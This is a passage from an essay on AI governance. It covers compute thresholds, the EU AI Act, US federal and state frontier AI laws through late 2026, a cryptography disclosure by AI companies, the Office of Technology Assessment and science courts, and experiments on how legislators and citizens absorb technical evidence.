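where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

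The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶, as California's law does now. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU threshold but below the two American ones.

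Training compute has advantages as a test. More of it has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Small companies won't reach the threshold by accident because they can't afford that much compute. Officials can also apply the rule without first settling how dangerous a model is.

In September 2024, six weeks after the AI Act entered into force, OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, including the tokens in its intermediate reasoning. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 therefore takes a hundred times as much compute, and often produces a better answer. Thresholds based on training compute do not count the compute used to answer.

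In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that scored about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. R1 was a further-trained version of an earlier model that used 37 billion parameters per token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training the earlier model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, and the further training added comparatively little. Snell and colleagues (2024) had already found that a small model given extra compute to answer could beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model had some chance of solving without it, since extra reasoning helps less when a model lacks the necessary knowledge.

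Better training methods also weaken the thresholds. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in August 2024 would take less than a tenth as many by December 2026. The estimate is rough, but there is little doubt that the compute needed is falling.

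The thresholds still catch the largest developers, which train models with far more compute. Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024, but only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. The EU's version comes close to this, since a company can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users. The EU and California started with similar rules, but the EU can correct its rule faster because the Commission can change the threshold without a new statute. California's law asks a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

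### Federal orders and state laws

Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above the threshold and to share their safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make this reporting routine, but never finished it. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

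California also began with a stronger plan than the one it adopted. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing among other things that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets a similar compute threshold but imposes much lighter duties. Large developers must publish their safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

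New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since also enacted a law, and that all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The institute, a free-market think tank, supports this approach because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

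Federal politicians spent much of this period trying to stop states from regulating AI, including through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The House proposed a moratorium on state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and a second attempt failed that autumn. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states continued to legislate.

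The White House changed its approach in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock writes that officials had spent the previous months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security. In early June, Trump signed an order that set up federal reviews of frontier models. The reviews are voluntary, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269 page Great American AI Act* (2026).

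### Congress in 2026

That same week Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would regulate frontier developers and pre-empt state AI laws for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about advanced AI. Bullock thinks the draft is the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

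Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it with the June draft. The deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours. The sponsors also added a spending test, which would cover a laboratory that has little revenue but spends enormous sums on development. They made both changes in seven weeks, so legislators can at least revise drafts quickly.

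In September Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and, again, override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An older Senate bill, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). By late September members had introduced dozens of AI bills, but the only one Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

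On September 29, President Trump and the heads of several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

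The Democrats won both chambers in November, and AI had been an issue in the campaign. Since then Senator Bernie Sanders has called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Elissa Slotkin has also called for a pause, and wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he could support a pause that included China and that everyone could verify, but he thinks this is unlikely. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can draft bills and persuade members but has no formal power over legislation. One of the three, George Whitesides, told Newsweek that AI is advancing faster than ever and "Congress needs to move just as quickly" (*AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress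 With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force; Commission enforcing since August 2026 | Yes |
| EU high-risk duties | Enacted; postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Not yet |
| EU nudification ban | In force since December 2 | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; applies from January 2027 | Not yet |
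| Illinois frontier law | Enacted | Yes, once its duties apply |
| Federal reviews of frontier models | Ordered in June 2026 | No |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No |
| FRONTIER Act; Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced | No |
| Senate duty of care with power to block models | Draft reported in September 2026 | No |
| Pause; ban on superintelligence; joint committee | Proposed | No |

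The bills in the table will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Agencies absorbed one technical finding about AI much faster than the other developments described in this section. On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish the methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

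The US government had already responded on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer, post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. Nobody has said when the companies first warned the US government, so the exact response time is unknown, but the public learned of the weaknesses only after both governments had understood them.

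This was easier than regulating AI models for several reasons. A few specialists can check a mathematical attack and agree on whether it works, and the NSA employs many such specialists. A remedy already existed, because American officials had feared that quantum computers would one day break the old algorithms. They started looking for post-quantum replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. The danger did not come from quantum computers, but the preparation was just as useful. Almost nobody except spies and thieves benefits from weak cryptography, so officials had no opposing interest to overcome. The NSA could also issue its advice without a new statute.

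Replacing the old algorithms will take much longer. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone, do not expect to finish their own switch until the first half of 2027.

### Slowness or unwillingness

Europe's missing standards are the best evidence that governments are simply slow. The EU had already agreed on the high-risk duties, and no majority had voted for the standards to be late, but slow preparation left it with a problem in August 2026. Postponing the duties was also a political decision, because the EU could have kept the dates and enforced the duties leniently at first. A preference for lighter regulation helps explain the choice. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the amendment as part of a programme to make European business more competitive.

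The United States is a cleaner test of whether procedure or politics delays AI laws, because Congress handles different AI questions under the same cumbersome procedures. In May 2025 it enacted the Take It Down Act, eleven months after a senator introduced the first version. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them. The House passed the final version by 409 votes to 2. Congress has still passed no general law on frontier AI. Most of the difference in speed must therefore come from politics.

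Some of that difference is honest disagreement. Members who accept roughly the same safety duties still disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Because most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes, this disagreement causes more delay than it would under simple majority rule, which makes it hard to separate the effects of disagreement from those of slow procedure.

The evidence that lobbying has weakened AI laws comes mostly from what happened to strong bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. After technology companies campaigned against a New York bill, its duties and fines were reduced between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, says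 that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws: "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it."

These outcomes could have causes other than lobbying. Legislators might copy industry practices because they are the only rules already known to be workable. The companies also disagree with each other, and Anthropic supported SB 53. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. They got most of what they wanted on high-risk systems, but the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. Lobbying probably weakened several laws, but nobody has measured by how much.

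The federal executive's lack of AI regulation was mainly a choice. Trump took one day to revoke Biden's order, and his administration then worked for over a year to prevent states from acting. When it changed its mind after the Mythos announcement, it had a new order in place within about two months, which shows that procedure had not been holding it back.

But officials can be unwilling to act because they are slow to learn. They dismissed the security risks until a company announced a model that could hack unusually well, and they might have acted sooner if they had understood earlier where AI was heading. This would be hard to prove, because the same officials had economic and ideological reasons to oppose regulation, and their June order was still voluntary.

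Faster lawmaking alone would not necessarily have produced more regulation. If the House could make law by itself, its ten-year moratorium on state AI rules would have taken effect before California or New York enacted their frontier AI laws.

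## Whether legislators take in technical facts

American officials might have taken AI's security risks seriously sooner if someone they trusted had explained the evidence to them. For nearly sixty years reformers have designed institutions to do this, and more recently researchers have run experiments on how politicians respond to facts.

### The science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz worried about what he called "mixed decisions", which depend on both unsettled science and political or moral judgement. A government deciding whether to allow a reactor must find out how much radiation it would release and judge how much is acceptable. Kantrowitz thought members of scientific advisory committees often arrived with their minds made up and were not accountable to the public. In 1967 he proposed handling the factual question in a separate public procedure, which journalists later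 named the science court.

In 1976 Kantrowitz chaired a task force for President Ford that worked out the details. *Science Court Experiment* (1976) describes a procedure with roughly these steps:

1. The organisers choose a dispute and invite interested groups to apply to argue each side.
2. They appoint judges who are scientists in neighbouring fields, because such people can follow the evidence but are less likely to have taken a side.
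3. Each side states its factual claims. Any claim that the other side does not challenge goes into the record as agreed.
4. The two sides cross-examine each other in public on the remaining claims, under a neutral referee.
5. The judges publish an opinion on each disputed claim, and admit it when the evidence is too weak to decide.

The judges would not recommend a policy, and their findings would stand only until new evidence arrived.

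*Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes how the proposal for a science court quickly gained support and then lost it. More than 250 people attended a meeting about the proposal in September 1976, both presidential candidates endorsed the principle, and 28 scientific organisations supported it by January 1977. The Carter administration then took office and did not pursue it. The governor of Minnesota suggested a science court to settle a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but after about a year of negotiation the electricity companies and the line's opponents still had not agreed to hold one.

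Some critics feared that people would treat a science court's findings as official truth and that scientists with minority views would lose funding. Others thought that courtroom methods reward winning more than accuracy, or that anyone who understood a dispute well enough to judge it would already have an opinion. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter is itself a political decision. For example, a hearing on whether a power line endangers health would leave out whether farmers should have to accept it on their land. This is a good reason not to treat the court's findings as the whole answer, but legislators could still use them as part of it.

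Kantrowitz blamed the failure on politicians and scientists in Washington, who he said did not want to help create "an institution that might not be easy to control". He also claimed two partial successes. The threat of a science court had brought the two sides together over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and professional societies had changed their advice. A federal energy agency had also used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. Later trials were small and mostly held at universities, on subjects such as missile defence and growth hormones for cows. *The Science Court Is Dead*, an introduction to a set of papers about the idea, concludes that the "marketplace for social innovation" had largely rejected it. Nobody has tried a full version on a question that a legislature was about to decide, so there is no evidence on whether legislators would listen.

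### Fact forums

Drexler admired Kantrowitz's idea and proposed a similar procedure, the fact forum, in *Engines of Creation*. Each side lists the facts it considers most important, in order. The discussion starts at the top of both lists, and a referee looks for wording both sides can accept. After several rounds of argument and cross-examination, a technical panel writes opinions on whatever is still in dispute, explaining what is known and what is uncertain. The forum publishes the arguments, the agreed statements and the panel's opinions, but gives no policy advice.

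A forum might have helped in Drexler's own argument with Smalley. A referee could have recorded that both accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, and asked a panel whether it would need water to work. Instead they exchanged open letters, and Congress passed its nanotechnology act without an agreed list of facts.

Fact forums have been tried even less than science courts. They also need both sides to agree to take part, which is the problem that stopped the Minnesota case. A group that benefits from public confusion has little reason to agree, although refusing might embarrass it. A legislature that wanted to know the facts could get around this by making participation a condition of testifying on a bill.

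### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because its members depended on experts from the executive branch, who often wanted money for their own projects. One of OTA's founders, Representative Charles Mosher, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes an office overseen by a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. Committee chairs or the board could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Staff gathered evidence with help from contractors and outside experts, and sent drafts out for review. They set out options for Congress without recommending one. In just over two decades the office produced about 750 publications, including full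 assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995.

The most common complaint was that OTA was slow. Participants in a 2018 workshop recalled that a report could take 18 months or more, though this is not a measured average. A Congress lasts 24 months, so a committee that requested an 18-month study on its first day would have had six months left to pass a bill. AI makes the problem worse because, at METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 32-fold during such a study. OTA also gave briefings, testimony and shorter papers, so members did not always have to wait for a full report.

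Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased, especially after it published a sceptical paper on President Reagan's missile defence plan in 1984. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still accusing OTA of being obsessed with proving the plan wrong.

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own staff. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort to cut funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), admitted that the office had "done a good job" but said other agencies could do the same work. A proposal to move a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service failed, and OTA closed in September 1995.

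In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman argues instead that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. She says scientific advice influences decisions only when people find it credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to a choice they face). OTA took most of a decade to become credible and legitimate, largely by keeping its board out of hiring and the choice of advisers, but it never became salient.

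Goldman is probably right about demand. Ordinary members could not request a study, so most of them had little reason to defend OTA when its budget came up. But she may overstate how trusted it was. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* that gives belief in OTA's bias as the most significant reason Republicans opposed bringing it back. Distrust would also reduce demand, since a member who suspects an office of bias is unlikely to bring it questions.

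### The replacement and the proposed revival

Congress gave some of OTA's work to GAO, its auditor, starting with a pilot study of biometric technology for border control. Congress wanted the results by June 2002, and GAO published them that November. GAO produced only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. In 2019 it created a larger science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 staff to as many as 140.

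More reports may not help if members of Congress and their staff don't have time to read them. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments, found that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and hearings by 63 percent over a similar period. The academy therefore recommended a new office to help committees recruit their own science advisers, as well as more work by GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

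On October 29, 2026, four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to replace OTA with a Congressional Office of Technology. Its lead sponsor, Mark Takano, said that "Congress cannot continue flying blind into the future" (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026). It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding, and it too will expire in January.

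Congress can restart OTA without a new law, because in 1995 it removed the office's funding but not its legal authority. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), signed by organisations and experts, asks congressional leaders for an initial $20 million. It argues that GAO and the Congressional Research Service have a different culture and mission and cannot fill the gap. The head of the Federation of American Scientists signed the letter, so Goldman's employer is campaigning for the revival she writes about.

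The two-week limit addresses the old complaint about speed, since at METR's doubling time AI task lengths would grow by only about 9 percent in two weeks. It could also create the demand that OTA lacked, because members remember who helped them before a vote. But two weeks is only long enough for an adviser to summarise existing research. A summary could explain what a compute threshold leaves out, for example, but it couldn't establish whether a new nanomaterial is toxic.

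Without its own office to assess technology, Congress learns about it from people with a stake in what it decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes lobbyists for AI companies offering draft bills to legislators. It also quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, who says that Congress must "dramatically increase" its basic knowledge before it can legislate meaningfully on AI.

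### Experiments on politicians

Politicians may ignore a good adviser's advice, misread it, understand it without changing their minds, or change their minds without acting. Experiments differ in which of these failures they test for.

The largest study of legislators' attention was about AI. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices with the help of an AI think tank. Some offices received a story about AI, others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. They also varied whether the emails stressed ethics or international competition. They then counted how many offices clicked on links or signed up for and attended a webinar.

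Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent compared with the control group, and stories by 34 percent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so for every 100 offices that responded in the control group, 128 would have responded to expert information in a group of the same size. It made no difference whether the emails stressed ethics or competition. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach them. But a click doesn't show that anyone understood the material, and it may have come from an assistant. The researchers sent the emails before the end of 2021, when few legislators had reason to think AI was urgent.

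Politicians can misread even simple figures. In "The Role of Evidence in Politics" (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues showed 954 Danish local politicians figures on user satisfaction with two providers of a service, such as two schools, and asked which had done better. When the providers had neutral names, the politicians' ideology made little difference to their answers. When labels identified one provider as public and the other as private, politicians often misread figures that went against their views. This is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to fit what they already believe. Giving the politicians more evidence strengthened the effect of their prior views.

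Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan found that politicians relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the information when they had to justify their evaluations. Ordinary citizens did not show this effect. Politicians have to defend positions as part of their job, so perhaps being asked for a justification prompted them to argue instead of checking the numbers.

Nathan Lee got a more hopeful result in "Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?" (2022). He surveyed American state and local policymakers and told some of them what experts had found about disputed policies. Members of both parties moved towards the experts' findings, even when these were awkward for their own side. Lee's participants received a clear conclusion, while the Danish politicians had to work one out from the figures, which may explain the difference. If so, an office that advises legislators should state plainly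 what experts agree on, not just send more data. However, Lee's survey was confidential, so politicians could agree with experts without political risk.

In a field experiment, Adam Zelizer randomly chose which members of an American state legislature would receive policy research on pending bills. He reports in "How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?" (2018) that the research made members more likely to co-sponsor the bills. Co-sponsoring is a public commitment, although a weaker one than a vote on final passage.

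"How Research Affects Policy" (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, reports experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay for research findings on early childhood programmes, and they changed their beliefs after learning them. In another, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to collect more tax. Learning about the research raised the chance that a municipality used the letters by 10 percentage points, from roughly a third. This is the best evidence that research can change what governments do. But a mayor can send the letters without winning a vote, and few people have strong feelings about them.

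Facts about voters' opinions can change how legislators vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexicans about a spending proposal and sent district results to a random half of the state's 70 representatives. Those who received the results were more likely to vote the way their districts wanted. This is weak evidence that technical facts would have the same effect, because legislators have an obvious reason to care what constituents think.

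| Study | Participants | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Over 7,300 US state legislative offices | Attention | Up 28% with expert information, 34% with stories |
| Baekgaard and colleagues | 954 Danish local politicians | Understanding | Prior views distorted it; more evidence made this worse |
| Lee | US state and local policymakers | Belief change | Both parties moved towards expert findings |
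| Zelizer | Members of one US state legislature | Co-sponsorship | More likely with research |
| Hjort and colleagues | Brazilian mayors and officials | Belief change; adoption of a policy | Beliefs changed; adoption up 10 percentage points |
| Butler and Nickerson | 70 New Mexico representatives | Votes | Closer to district opinion |

None of these experiments measured how fast politicians learn. Hjort and colleagues come closest by checking what the municipalities were doing 15 to 24 months later, but they did not compare quicker and slower ways of informing mayors. The claim that legislators learn too slowly for modern technology therefore rests on histories and on complaints such as Liccardo's. The experiments are more useful for showing where politicians fail to learn, most clearly on subjects where they have already taken a side.

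### How AI became partisan

AI was not a partisan issue among American state legislators at first. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed them in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four sets of debates on AI laws. Of the legislators surveyed, 65 percent preferred to start regulating AI at once rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Given two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one that called them easy to address.

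The parties disagreed more about particular uses and remedies. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. Support for formal government regulation was 67 percent among Democrats and 38 percent among Republicans. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, so these percentages are rough.

In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first said that such software might be racially biased, and opponents called the problem speculative. The sponsor then concentrated on secrecy, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept one that opened its documentation to the public, and passed the bill unanimously without settling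 whether such software was biased. The bail industry, which would lose business if courts released more people without bail, also helped the bill.

In Illinois, by contrast, agreement between the parties weakened. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly only apparent. Democrats may have supported a weak rule as a first step, and Republicans to avoid a stronger one.

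Academic experts may have influenced legislators in Colorado. In 2021 insurers and business groups fought civil rights and consumer groups over a bill on AI in insurance pricing. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. The next year six academics spoke or wrote in support of a bill to restrict facial recognition by police and schools, and it won some Republican votes. But the second bill had other advantages. It restricted public bodies instead of private companies, the police were divided, and only two witnesses opposed it.

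All four cases are laws that passed, and all predate ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues think agreement has since become harder as lobbying has become better organised and proposals stricter, although they did not measure this. Their survey also suggests that reviving OTA could be difficult, because Republican legislators were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support more government capacity and expertise in AI. But both parties ranked academics second among seven groups worth listening to on AI's ethical and social effects. A new office might therefore keep Republican support more easily if members see it as a way to consult outside scientists rather than as another part of the government.

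## Whether citizens take in technical facts

The New Mexico legislators who received local poll results voted more as their districts wanted, which is reassuring only if voters understand what they are asking for. Most people know little about any new technology, and experiments on what happens when they learn more seem to conflict. Reading a short text can make people with different values disagree more, while people who study a subject together for weeks often learn a good deal without becoming more divided.

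### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

In December 2006 Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues surveyed about 1,850 Americans online. Of those who read nothing about nanotechnology before answering, 81 percent had heard little or nothing about it, yet 89 percent had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Earlier polls had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it better, and many commentators therefore expected support to grow as the facts spread. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan, Braman, Slovic and colleagues, 2009) tested that prediction.

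Before giving their opinions, 350 of the participants read two short paragraphs. One listed benefits, including stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new ways to treat disease. The other explained that research on the risks was inconclusive, that some nanomaterials might harm people who breathed them in, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy.

Reading the paragraphs made no significant difference overall. Among those who read nothing, 53 percent thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 57 percent of those who read the text. But the researchers had also asked about values. Individualists want markets and people left alone, while communitarians give more weight to the group's needs. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences in rank, and egalitarians want to reduce them. This table gives average scores on a four-point scale, where higher scores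 mean seeing more benefit relative to risk.

| Outlook | Read nothing | Read both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarian | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarian | 2.67 | 2.58 |

Individualists were slightly less keen on nanotechnology than communitarians without the text, but 0.19 points keener with it. Liberals and conservatives also swapped places, though all these shifts were small. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to confirm an effect in the predicted direction, but the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was still not statistically significant by the usual standard.

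Kahan calls the mechanism cultural cognition. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) explain in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that people find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is also good for society. An individualist who admires business tends to doubt claims of danger, because those claims would justify regulating business. An egalitarian who blames industry for inequality finds the same claims easy to believe. The theory also explains the earlier polls, since people who already like technology are more likely to read about it.

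How people judge nanotechnology also depends on which uses are emphasized. When Kahan's team stressed its use in consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit and egalitarians more risk. The pattern reversed when the team stressed its use in monitoring pollution.

Kahan's team found a similar split in a second national sample, but other researchers have had mixed results with the broader idea. James Druckman and Toby Bolsen reported in 2011 that people who had already formed an opinion on carbon nanotubes or genetically modified food interpreted new facts in light of that opinion, which supports Kahan. But for "The Elusive Backfire Effect" (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter corrected politicians' false claims on dozens of issues and hardly ever saw people move away from the facts. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment,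 and people with opposed views mostly moved in the same direction.

These later experiments don't directly contradict the one on nanotechnology. Most of them, like Lee's survey of policymakers, gave people evidence that pointed one way, whereas Kahan's participants read two paragraphs and decided for themselves which to take more seriously.

### The Cambridge review board

The best-known case of lay people judging a new technology began in 1976, when Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research and some of its own scientists objected. The City Council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first hearing on June 23, the day NIH released its national guidelines. After a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The moratorium covered experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories,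 the two most secure kinds. The council also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, but the city manager expected this to create antagonism and rejected it in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). The members he chose included a physician, a public health nurse, a nun who nursed at a Catholic hospital, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a former mayor. Cambridge Day reports that none of the members had experience of biological research, though it counts seven members and the city manager's letter named more.

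They had to decide whether research in P3 laboratories might harm public health in the city. They met twice a week for four months and, like a jury, heard arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. Probably the most important, according to The Harvard Crimson, was that researchers would have to use specially weakened bacteria in every P3 experiment. The rules Cambridge adopted also put laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the work, according to the National Library of Medicine. In February the council unanimously made almost all of the proposals law. Even Alfred Vellucci, the mayor who had led the opposition, voted for them.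 George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate who had opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement".

The process took seven months from the council's vote to the law, which is fast compared with most of the American rules whose timing researchers have measured. The city also planned for revision. By December 1977 a standing citizens' committee was overseeing the research, and *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three members of the old board advising the committee on its oversight.

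Nobody tested the board members' knowledge before and after they served, so the evidence that they understood the science is indirect. Cambridge Day suggests that the scientists who favoured the research argued their case more skilfully, and a skilful argument can persuade a lay panel even when it is wrong. But the existing data also supported those scientists, and later experiments supported the board's conclusion. Cambridge later became one of the world's main biotechnology centres, so the extra rules evidently did not drive the work away.

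### A month on human enhancement

The National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008 did measure what people learned. Its subject was the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities, for example with brain implants. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes how 74 people at six sites across the United States read a 61-page briefing, met for a weekend, and questioned experts during nine two-hour online sessions. They met again for a second weekend, when each site wrote recommendations that all its members could accept. Each participant received $500, so the stipends alone came to about $37,000.

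*Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) reports that participants' average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3. Participants also became much surer of what they knew, as their average rose from 3.7 to 9.0 out of a possible 12 on a second scale that rewarded confident correct answers and penalised confident mistakes.

Participants also formed opinions. Before the forum, 55 percent had no view on whether the benefits of using nanotechnology for human enhancement outweighed the risks. Afterwards, only 3 percent had no view. The share who saw more benefit than risk rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share who saw more risk from 6 to 28 percent. Participants also distinguished more between uses. Opposition to implants that would send information from one brain to another rose from 30 to 51 percent, but support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89 percent.

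Cobb could not show that the facts changed people's minds. Participants' knowledge scores did not explain their opinions or how those opinions changed. The test may have asked about facts that had no bearing on the choices, or people may have been responding to each other's values. The study also had no control group, and only 9 percent of its volunteers were Republicans, compared with 27 percent of the American public.

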